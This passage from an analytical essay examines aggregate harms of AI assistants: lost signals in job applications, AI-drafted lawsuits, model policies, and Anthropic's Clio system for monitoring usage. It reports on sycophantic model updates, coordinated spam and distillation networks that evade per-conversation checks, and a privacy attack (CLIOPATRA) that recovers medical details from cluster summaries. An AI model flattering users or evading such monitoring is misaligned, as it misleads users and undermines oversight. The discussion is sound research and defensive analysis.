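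Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people representing themselves held steady at about 11 per cent for roughly two decades, but was 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. The detector had raised one false alarm in 800 checks of earlier complaints.

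Everyone gained access to the new models at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. But the pattern suggests that it played a part. Self-representation grew in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a well-organised account of what happened, but hardly at all in patent and securities cases, which need lasting expertise. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and a claim is a one-page form. If the rise were simply due to people becoming poorer or more quarrelsome, small claims would probably have increased too.

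It is less clear whether the courts have much more work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that self-represented cases rose by 86 per cent between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases with lawyers rose by 21 per cent and the total rose by 29 per cent. But 2022 was a low starting point, and the paper's figures imply that the total was only about 4 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2019. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares average quarterly filings before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from 2008 onwards, and finds a rise of 2.9 per cent.

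So the mix of cases has changed more than their number. Self-represented cases can still take more of a judge's time, because judges have to screen them and must read badly drafted complaints generously. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 per cent more entries in their first 180 days than the average before AI, and they were not ending sooner. This is good evidence of a growing load, but not of the runaway delays in the queue example, because docket entries do not measure judges' hours or other people's waiting times.

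### What effort used to reveal

Even an institution with plenty of staff can be misled when submissions no longer indicate how committed their senders are. In the public-comment example by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, officials misread admissible comments from verified authors because they still take fluency and volume as signs of commitment.

Suppose 1,000 people live beside the site of a planned waste plant and strongly oppose it, while 50,000 people elsewhere mildly support it. When a comment takes three hours to write, 400 neighbours and 100 supporters send one. When an AI assistant cuts that to five minutes, 800 neighbours and 8,000 supporters send one. Officials who treat the number of comments as a measure of strong feeling will conclude that the supporters now care much more than the neighbours, although nobody's feelings have changed. However, the split in comments is now closer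 to the split in the population, so an agency that wanted a headcount would be better informed than before.

Effort can also indicate ability. In a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a demanding action signals ability if it is easier for able people than for others, so that mainly the able find it worth taking. Imagine 100 applicants for a job, of whom 20 are able. If 16 of the able applicants and 8 of the other 80 write a tailored letter, a tailored letter has a two-in-three chance of coming from someone able. If all 100 use AI to write one, the chance falls to one in five, the same as for an applicant picked at random.

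In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea with data from Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short tasks. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored application letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job. The researchers measured effort as the time between when an applicant first opened the job post and when they sent the application.

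| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average score of letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row shows how much more an applicant could charge, without reducing her chance of getting the job, if her letter scored one standard deviation higher. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. The later figures for letters come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. The first two rows show that employers dealt with the queue mostly by leaving applications unread. Applications rose partly because there were more applicants, about 135,000 in the later period compared with 92,000 in the earlier one.

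Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and workers who sent more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even then, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average. The website introduced its own AI tool in April 2023, and among letters written with it, those that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star ratings. Tailoring scores varied more than before, whereas AI-assisted short stories became more alike in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but employers could no longer tell much about an applicant from the differences.

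To estimate what would happen if letters lost all their value, Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent, but the combined gains to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. This scenario is more extreme than the one they observed in the real market, where the value of a better letter had fallen by 42 per cent.

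Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's AI tool using 5 million letters from 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. Access made letters more tailored, especially for people whose earlier letters were less tailored. But after the launch, the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Applicants who wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring them because other applicants used AI and employers could not tell the difference.

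Employers turned instead to applicants' records on the website. The correlation between replies and reputation scores, which reflect past work, rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the five months after the launch. This is compatible with the simulation, because employers can hire the same number of people while choosing different ones.

### Polished papers

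Scientific writing seems to have lost a similar clue. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers researchers post online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for later abstracts whose word choice resembled the rewrites. They treated an author's first such abstract as the start of AI use, and compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had not started.

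Starting to use AI was associated with 36.2 per cent more papers in an archive that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9 per cent more in a biology archive, and 59.8 per cent more in one for social science and related fields. These estimates may be too high, because someone who is already writing more papers has more chances to trigger the AI detector.

The researchers also measured the complexity of the writing from the length of its sentences and words. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, but in AI-assisted papers it now seems to be weak evidence of careless work.

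The detector may explain part of the reversal. It misses authors who heavily edit what the AI writes, so the papers it catches may come from less careful people. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. They measured the rise in output, but they are predicting when they warn that polished but weak papers could saturate the literature and bury important ideas.

### Who gets in when writing is cheap

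The effort and fluency that writing required also kept out people with something worth saying. In the same study, the association between AI and output was strongest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0 to 89.3 per cent depending on the archive, compared with 23.7 to 46.2 per cent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the difference is what one would expect if the difficulty of writing in English had been holding people back.

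If the difficulty of drafting a complaint had mainly kept weak cases out of court, easier drafting should have let in weaker ones. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases, judging by their outcomes. This suggests that the difficulty had kept out many claims about as good as those that were filed.

Cohen-Sasson found less favourable results in 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants in two large categories of case. Among recent complaints that did not use a court's standard form, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6 per cent of the others. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law but were no more likely to win. More of them came from people who appeared to be suing for the first time, so a few habitual litigants probably did not produce them all. Inexperience may also explain some of the dismissals.

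On these figures, the effort of drafting was probably only a weak sign of a case's merit, since nearly two in five of the AI-flagged cases escaped dismissal. The people who filed these cases may not have gained much, because starting a lawsuit mainly helps people who have a chance of obtaining a remedy.

Newcomers may also lose some of what they gain. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that editors who can no longer judge by the writing may rely more on an author's reputation and university. The employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to past work. A capable beginner can now write as good a letter as an established worker, but has no past work to show.

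### Whether AI can do the reading

Institutions can also use AI, and this may be enough to keep the queue short. If software tripled the office's capacity to 300 submissions a day, it could receive 285 a day and still deal with each in an average of 0.07 days. The gain is smaller if a person has to make the final decision. A judge who receives perfect summaries still has to decide every case, so the queue moves only as fast as the judge decides. A faster office may also attract more submissions.

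Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that software for sorting submissions itself becomes an important filter. If it wrongly sets aside 2 per cent of 50,000 genuine comments, officials never hear from 1,000 people. If many agencies use the same software, it may set aside comments from the same people at each agency, just as employers that share a hiring algorithm can all miss the same candidate.

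Employers cannot recover the lost signal by reading letters faster. If able and less able applicants are now equally likely to send any given letter, an employer learns nothing about an applicant's ability from reading it. Scoring letters with software does not help, because a score computed from a letter cannot contain information about the writer that the letter lacks.

The Freelancer.com data illustrate the point, since the reader there was already a language model. Before ChatGPT, its scores predicted which hired workers would earn five stars, but afterwards they did not. The later sample was fairly small (1,659 hired workers), so a weak relationship may remain.

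Automated reading is more useful when a submission can be judged from its text alone. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it or how long it took. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could check a paper's claims and look for inconsistent methods, though they are unsure how well this would work. In the waste plant consultation, software could find the 60 comments among 8,800 that mention a road prone to flooding, which would be useful to know even if an assistant had written all of them. But it could not tell from the wording which people would have spent an evening writing a comment themselves.

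Some of that information still exists outside the text. On Freelancer.com, the time people spent on an application continued to predict a good result after ChatGPT's release, but it was stored in click records that employers could not see. If the website displayed the time beside each letter, applicants would have a reason to leave the page open while the AI wrote, and employers would soon learn as little from the time as they do from the letter.

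## What a model can take into account in one conversation

A reviewer can be right to accept an answer that does a little harm. In the accountancy case, once students have taken all 40,000 jobs, each further student who follows the assistant's advice adds one person to the surplus. Only one in ten follows it, so every ten of these later answers add one surplus accountant on average. The reviewer can't see this, so an output judged individually harmless may still make the world slightly worse.

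Whether each output does some expected harm affects what we can reasonably ask of a model. If each one does, a model with enough information could weigh that harm against the benefit to the user. If no single output does any, the reason to answer differently has to come from outside the conversation.

### Whether tiny contributions count

Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each use a machine on one victim. One turn of the machine's switch increases the pain too little for the victim to notice, but each torturer turns it a thousand times, which causes severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

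Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" were still acting wrongly, and offered two explanations. An effect might matter morally even if nobody can notice it. Or an act that harms nobody by itself might be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The second explanation needs a rule for deciding which acts belong to the set. For example, an answer that recommends accounting belongs to the million answers that cause a glut, but it may also belong to the first 400,000, which only fill a shortage.

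Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), argued that the expected effects of each act are enough to explain why it is wrong. Suppose that every thousandth act triggers a loss of 1,000, and the other 999 do no damage. Someone who doesn't know where her act will fall in the sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the loss, so her expected loss is 1. If she gains 0.4 from acting, she should hold back, even though 999 of every thousand such acts do only good, because a thousand people like her would together gain 400 and lose 1,000.

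Kagan thought the torturers' case has the same structure. If a victim were asked after each turn of the switch how much it hurts, the answer would be "hardly at all" at the start and "terribly" at the end, so it must change at some turn. Whoever made that turn made a difference that the victim can notice.

Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that a victim could change the word they use for their pain without feeling any difference, because no exact amount of pain separates one description from the next. She also questioned whether a large combined loss means that the expected loss from one act must be large enough to matter. In 2019, Mark Budolfson made a similar point about buying meat. Shops throw away unsold stock and suppliers keep some slack, so one purchase may be much less likely to affect production than a simple average suggests.

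A buffer can greatly change the expected cost of one more act. Suppose a sewage works can treat 999 tanker loads a day and starts each morning with empty tanks. The thousandth load on any day causes a spill that costs 1,000, however many loads follow. The number of loads other drivers bring each day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. If they average 600 loads, one more has practically no chance of being the thousandth, and its expected cost is about zero. If they average 999, the chance is about 0.8 per cent and the expected cost is about 8. A buffer that only delays the loss does not change the expected cost in this way. For example, a warehouse with 5,000 spare items that reorders in batches of 1,000 still places one order for every thousand sales.

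The institutions that AI users write to are more like the sewage works. In the example of the office that can handle 100 submissions a day, the same extra letter adds 4.75 days to other people's combined waiting time when 95 submissions arrive each day, but only about 0.21 days when 80 arrive.

A loss of variety is closer to the torturers' case. When one more person compares time to a river, nobody can notice that the range of metaphors people use has shrunk, and there may be no single model's answer that makes it noticeably smaller. If Nefsky is right, expected value may not explain what is wrong with any one of those answers.

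### One policy behind many answers

A developer can act without settling this dispute. Parfit's harmless torturers are a thousand people who each control one button, but when a million students consult the same assistant, one response policy produces all the answers. The developer is therefore like a torturer under the old method, who turned one switch a thousand times and could hardly say that none of the turns made a difference. This comparison is only about control, since the developer presumably means well. Recommending accounting to all the students produces a surplus of 60,000, and recommending it to only 400,000 of them produces none, so the whole difference comes from the developer's choice of policy.

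The assistant could follow the better policy without sharing information between conversations. In each one, it would recommend accounting with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise suggest another understaffed profession. If students decide independently, the number who become accountants would almost always be between 39,400 and 40,600. A careers adviser would still approve of each answer.

A developer can control only the advice its own users get. If the assistant served only a quarter of the students, and rival systems recommended accounting to all the others, about 75,000 people would follow the rivals' advice. That would create a surplus of at least 35,000 whatever the first assistant did.

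### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices". It recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If they all asked which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most would probably be curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them what to keep apart. Claude should be more cautious if they asked for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Anthropic also says that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. It adds that thinking in policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

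Suppose a share p of the senders would each do harm h, and the others would each gain b. Answering is worthwhile when (1 − p)b is greater than ph. When one sender in a million is dangerous, refusing makes sense only if that person could do about a million times as much harm as each of the others would gain. Help with a biological weapon could meet that condition.

But this sum treats the senders separately, so their total number cancels out. In the accountancy case, all the students are honest, so p is zero and imagining 1,000 of them leads to the same verdict as imagining one. If one in ten became accountants, 1,000 students would supply 100 to a country that needs 40,000. The glut appears only when someone imagines a million students and considers the combined effect of their acting on the same advice.

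Other parts of the constitution come closer to addressing aggregate harm. Anthropic warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". It wants Claude to favour approaches that avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". On political subjects, Claude should by default give balanced information and avoid volunteering opinions. This default would prevent the simplest kind of influence, in which a model recommends the same side to everyone. It would be harder to apply to the assistant that tends to begin its election answers with the economy, since each answer could be balanced and contain no opinion.

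Anthropic also asks Claude to consider itself one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them. This safeguard could be stronger or weaker than human conscience because copies of a model share one policy. Some of the tax office's 10,000 clerks would have refused an order to harass the government's opponents, whereas 10,000 copies of one model would probably almost all refuse or almost all comply.

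OpenAI's counterpart is its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version acknowledges that "Not all risks from AI can be mitigated through model behavior alone". An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, summarises one principle as "avoiding steering users with an agenda". This bears directly on public opinion, although a model can lean one way by accident, without an agenda. The main changes listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises, and clarity about what the model can do, rather than effects across users.

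Apparently no one has published a test of whether models follow the advice to think in policies. OpenAI reported early tests of general adherence to its Model Spec in February 2025, but a model could do well on those tests and still give a million students the same recommendation. Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

Researchers could easily test whether a model takes other users into account by asking it the same careers question several thousand times, sometimes adding how many other students are asking, how many usually follow the advice and how many jobs there are. If it does, its recommendations should spread across more careers when those figures imply a glut, and stay the same as without them when they don't. The researchers would need to count what the model recommends, because it might write thoughtfully about other users and still recommend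 accounting every time.

### One change for every user

Working on the model is attractive because a single update can change the answers that all of a company's users receive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please, without having to persuade millions of people to prefer a less flattering assistant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this a partial success, because the withdrawal dealt with some of the behaviour but left in place the training incentives that encourage it.

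A developer can also make changes that users have little reason to make. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment had no incentive to give up the AI's ideas, but a developer could offer different ideas to different writers and perhaps preserve most of each writer's gain. Judging by the tutoring chatbot in the school mathematics trial, design can help with learning too.

The same reach makes a mistake more serious. An update meant to correct one political lean can introduce another for every user at once, whereas newspapers that overcorrect probably won't all do so in the same direction on the same day.

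### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that changing models can do much to prevent misuse. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. Such an email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model writing the email does not see. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

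Disinformation raises the same difficulty. People running a campaign can ask a model to summarise real news stories accurately, then add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be placed where the damage would occur, such as in software that scans incoming email.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* compares a model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still carries out one step of a fraud. Banks also have transaction limits and alarms for unusual patterns, so they do not depend on the teller to notice. The essay warns that a model's polite refusals can make matters worse by leading software developers to think they need no such controls. That is plausible, but the essay does not measure how often it happens.

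In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argued that choosing well takes care and that blanket statements against either approach do not help.

The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse. They accept exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they do not claim that alignment work is useless. O'Keefe's summary does not contradict the claim that a model often lacks context. The remaining question is how much a model can do about each type of harm.

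Aggregate harm gives some support to both. A model that advises a student doesn't know about other people's conversations, much as a model that writes an email doesn't know about the link. But the student, unlike a misuser, isn't trying to get around the model's safeguards. If a developer makes careers advice more varied, few students will have reason to undo the change. A modest improvement to the model may therefore stay effective for longer against aggregate harm than against phishing.

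### What training can change

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort their seven risks to democratic and social systems by how each relates to alignment.

| Relation to alignment | Risks | What better training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of it | More submissions than officials can read; more material than people can check; institutions that need citizens less | Very little about the underlying cause |
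| Caused by it | A narrower range of ideas; flattery that hardens beliefs; a developer's values entering public services | Reduce the effect, at some cost |
| Worsened by its limits | Official and corporate decisions that nobody can properly audit | Help with the technical part |

The entry on developers' values describes alignment that works as intended. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's view of which requests are acceptable and which arguments are legitimate, unless it has the skill and authority to change the defaults. More accurate training would make the model reflect those values more closely. The technical difficulty in the last row is that the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its decision, so an official cannot rely on it as they would on testimony given under cross-examination. Better methods could narrow that gap, but they would not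 give anyone time to review millions of decisions or a legal right to see them.

The division is less tidy for variety than the table suggests, because a model favours common ideas even before preference training. But a developer could still train a model to give more varied answers, by scoring them in pairs instead of one at a time. Return to the model that compares time to a river, which earns a rating of 1.2, or a glacier, which earns 1.0. Let a pair's score be the average of its two ratings, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the metaphors differ. If the model chooses the river with probability p, independently each time, the expected score is

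1 + 0.2p + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) = 1 + 1.2p − p².

This is highest when p is 0.6. Without the bonus, and ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best choice would be the river every time. The variety lowers the average rating from 1.2 to 1.12.

Developers would have to decide where to accept that tradeoff. Rewarding different answers would make no sense when people ask whether antibiotics cure colds. Political questions are harder, because few people would want an assistant to choose a position at random for each voter. It could describe several positions to everyone, but then everyone would read the same selection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that variety can conflict with the consistency and safety that developers also want.

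Flattery is probably easier to reduce, because some of it shows up in a single conversation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, who found that models became significantly less accurate when users signalled that they believed misinformation. Testers can check for this by asking the same factual question with and without stating the false belief. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest training models in groups, in settings where flattery worsens the group's results and honest disagreement improves them.

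Small changes of this kind can have large effects over a long conversation, though not for every user. In the earlier example of the angry user, suppose training made each reply express 90 per cent of the user's anger instead of 95. The multiplier would fall from 1.045 to 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, and the anger would slowly fade. If the user added 15 per cent in each round instead of 10, the multiplier would be 1.035 and the anger would still grow. The developer also has to resist training for user approval, even if it measures success that way, because users sometimes approve of answers that leave them less able to decide for themselves.

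In one conversation, a model can do little about how many letters a planning office receives. Even a perfectly honest model makes letters easy to write, and the total depends on how many people want to send one. A model can make each letter quicker to read. If concise drafting cut the time officials spend on each submission by 5 per cent, an office that receives 99 a day and could previously handle 100 would be able to handle about 105. The average time to a decision would fall from one day to 0.16 days. But officials spend some of their handling time checking facts and making decisions, which shorter letters may not speed up, and another modest rise in the number of letters would bring the delays back.

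### Facts missing from the conversation

Whether recommending accounting 40 per cent of the time is a good policy depends on facts that no student's question contains, such as how many students are asking. If two million consult the assistant instead of one million, the same policy produces twice as many accountants. The model may have learned roughly how many people leave school each year, but it cannot tell from one conversation how many of them are asking it this question.

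A model also has no information about what other systems are recommending. Rival assistants might be steering students toward accounting or away from it, and the right response would be opposite in the two cases. Two companies that noticed the same shortage of nurses could each adjust their assistants' advice to fill it, and together steer too many students into nursing.

A model has just as little information about what happens after the conversation. The one-in-ten figure is the share of students who follow the advice after closing the chat. If students came to trust the assistant more and one in five followed its advice, the number of new accountants would double even though the answers stayed the same. A returning user might mention having enrolled, but if a student never comes back, the model can't tell whether she took the advice.

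The hardest thing to know is what would have happened without the model. Some of the 100,000 students who chose accounting might have done so anyway, perhaps because a parent suggested it. If 30,000 would have, an assistant that never recommended accounting would replace a surplus of 60,000 with a shortage of 10,000. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how much difference its help makes, for example when information is freely available. A model can often judge whether a fact is easy to find elsewhere, but it has much less evidence about what a particular person would otherwise have decided.

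Connecting the model to the web would fill some of these gaps, but official enrolment figures usually appear after students have made their choices. If somebody had collected current numbers, a developer could also include them in the background instructions for every conversation.

### Why refusal is a poor tool

When a model cannot tell whether an answer will add to some wider harm, refusing to give one still has downsides, so Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". A refusal also acts as a policy that applies to everyone who makes a similar request. If an assistant refused careers advice to all million students, it would deprive the first 40,000 would-be accountants of advice that would have helped both them and the country.

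Refusing everyone is sometimes reasonable. In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss sexual images that people make without the subject's consent. A model has no information about whether the subject has agreed, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing all requests for intimate images. They consider that worthwhile, because it burdens legitimate users much less than a refusal to write any emails would. With aggregate harm, nearly every request is legitimate, so a blanket refusal gives up nearly all of the benefit.

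Refusing to help would also hurt some people more than others. If an assistant stopped drafting comments on the proposed waste plant, officials would have fewer to read, but the people most likely to stop commenting would be those with little time or little confidence in writing. A well-funded campaign could still pay someone to write its comments.

Kagan's calculation does sometimes favour refusal. If each act causes an expected loss of 1 and gives the user a gain of 0.4, people are better off overall without it. But gains vary, and a user who would gain 3 should go ahead. An economist would normally suggest charging 1 for each act, so that only people who gain more than that would choose to act. A model that refuses everyone cannot separate these people from the rest, and if it asks users how much they need its help, they will soon learn to exaggerate.

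A refusal may not prevent the act. A student who can't get careers advice from one assistant can ask another, which may recommend accounting to everyone. The first developer then loses its influence over her choice and most of its chance of learning what she chose.

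## How a developer can observe patterns across users

A model in one conversation has no information about how many other students are asking for careers advice, but its developer can find out from the usage logs, which store everyone's conversations. People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many are private, so developers have begun to use AI models to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude.

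### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and has a small AI model answer the same questions about each one, such as what the user wanted and which language they wrote in. The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. It might summarize a student's conversation as "The user asked which careers have good job prospects".

Clio then gives each of these summaries an embedding, as Doshi and Hauser did with short stories, and groups them using k-means, a standard method. K-means places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In a large sample, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because it could help people who coordinate many accounts work out how much activity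 would go unnoticed.

Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 of its summaries and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Another check removes descriptions that could identify a person or a small group. A model then sorts the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with scientific research and work down to a topic like cancer immunology. Analysts ordinarily see only these descriptions and some statistics about each cluster.

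The patterns a developer can find with Clio depend on the questions it is set up to answer. If those questions covered only what users wanted, Clio could show a large cluster of students seeking careers advice without showing that they had all received the same answer. To foresee a glut of accountants, the developer would have to add a question about which profession the assistant recommended.

### How accurate the clusters are

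To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar collection about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers attribute part of this drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably worsened both the test conversations and the sorting.

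This mainly tested how well Clio sorts conversations, because the researchers gave it the list of topics for the last step. When Clio generated its own broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for political influence could easily overlook that heading. Conversations written by Claude may also be easier for Claude to sort than real ones. In a check on 200 real conversations, however, human reviewers judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics.

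Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarizing them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would pay about $18 million a year to analyse them all, while a sample of a million would cost about $490.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and extended its use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing the results.

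### The spam network

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post accompanying the paper, describes a pattern that was not visible in single conversations. In September 2024, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts turned out to be automated, and somebody was using them to produce spam that would push websites up the search results. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer who saw one of these requests would have had no reason to object, because choosing keywords is an ordinary marketing task. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

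Looking across accounts also showed that the requests were alike and that their senders were working together. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive networks they found varied their wording in ways that would have evaded a simple search for repeated text, but Clio grouped the requests by meaning. Similar networks remain a problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes fraudulent accounts that collect Claude's answers in bulk so that another company can copy its abilities.

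The spam network was an easier case than the students would be, because Anthropic already had a rule against coordinated abuse and could stop the harm by banning the accounts. A million students who independently ask for careers advice break no rule, and a large cluster of them would look like evidence that the product was useful. To look for harm there, someone would have to suspect that giving so many similar answers was itself a problem.

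The spam case also depended on running Clio with fewer privacy protections than usual. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Staff could have seen the spam without this access, but they needed it to remove the accounts responsible.

### Counting a rare pattern

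A sample can measure even a rare pattern precisely. If a share p of n randomly chosen conversations has some feature, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a pattern appears in 0.1 per cent of a sample of a million conversations, the margin of error is 0.006 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 0.094 and 0.106 per cent. If the share in another sample of a million a month later were 0.11 per cent, the difference would be just large enough to suggest a real increase.

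Very rare patterns are harder to measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002 per cent broke Anthropic's election rules. If the last figure is a share of all 250,000 conversations, it represents about five, and the true share could plausibly be between 0.0006 and 0.005 per cent.

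The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, so the real margin is wider if a few accounts produce many of them. It also assumes that every label is correct. Suppose 0.1 per cent of conversations have some feature, and a model detects nine in ten of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The measured share would be about 0.19 per cent, almost twice the true figure. A larger sample would not correct this, because the error comes from the labelling.

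In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI instead chose the categories in advance, such as whether a message was about work and whether the user wanted information or a finished piece of writing. Software removed identifying details from messages in about 1.1 million conversations, and AI models then sorted the messages into these categories without anyone on the team reading them. To check the labels, the researchers compared the models' judgements with people's on a public collection of chats.

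Trends are easier to follow with fixed categories, which stay the same from month to month, than with Clio's clusters, which can change from one run to the next. But fixed categories cover only what someone thought to ask about. A category for writing tasks would probably have grouped the spam network's requests with all the others, while Clio's clustering revealed them without a keyword search. A developer can use clusters to discover a pattern and then a fixed question to track it.

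### Whether the summaries leak

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues thought one would be difficult to apply to descriptions written in ordinary language, so they used several imperfect protections in sequence. In their audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

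Finding no leaks is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence when there are few clusters to check. If each cluster had about 100 conversations, as the researchers assumed in estimating the cost, there would have been only about 50 clusters. Even if 5 per cent of all clusters leaked private details, a sample of 50 would include no leaks about one time in 13. The auditor was also an AI model. It scored 98 per cent on a set of test cases, but it may miss the same private details as the similar model that was meant to remove them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

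In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how easily cluster summaries can leak details from the underlying conversations. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable details in many of them, such as invented email addresses. He then clustered the conversations and summarized each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted details appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. When he published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and automatically blanked out anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or another planted detail, no leaks remained.

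Neither result applies directly to Clio, which instructs its models not to quote private details. Summaries that quote users will sometimes quote something private, and Mehta says a high leak rate is expected. The defence's perfect result overstates how well it protects users, because he designed the filter to recognise the kinds of detail he had planted. It would not catch a description such as "the only vet in a small island town".

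The defence reduced the number of published clusters by 41 per cent, from 54 to 32, but the remaining clusters still contained 93 per cent of the planted details. The defence therefore probably removed many small topics that together accounted for few conversations.

The hardest test so far is a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio and added specially written conversations to its data. They assumed that an attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could read the published cluster descriptions. The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65 per cent of the target conversations, all of which were artificial. Its confident answers were almost always right, and AI privacy checks missed major leaks.

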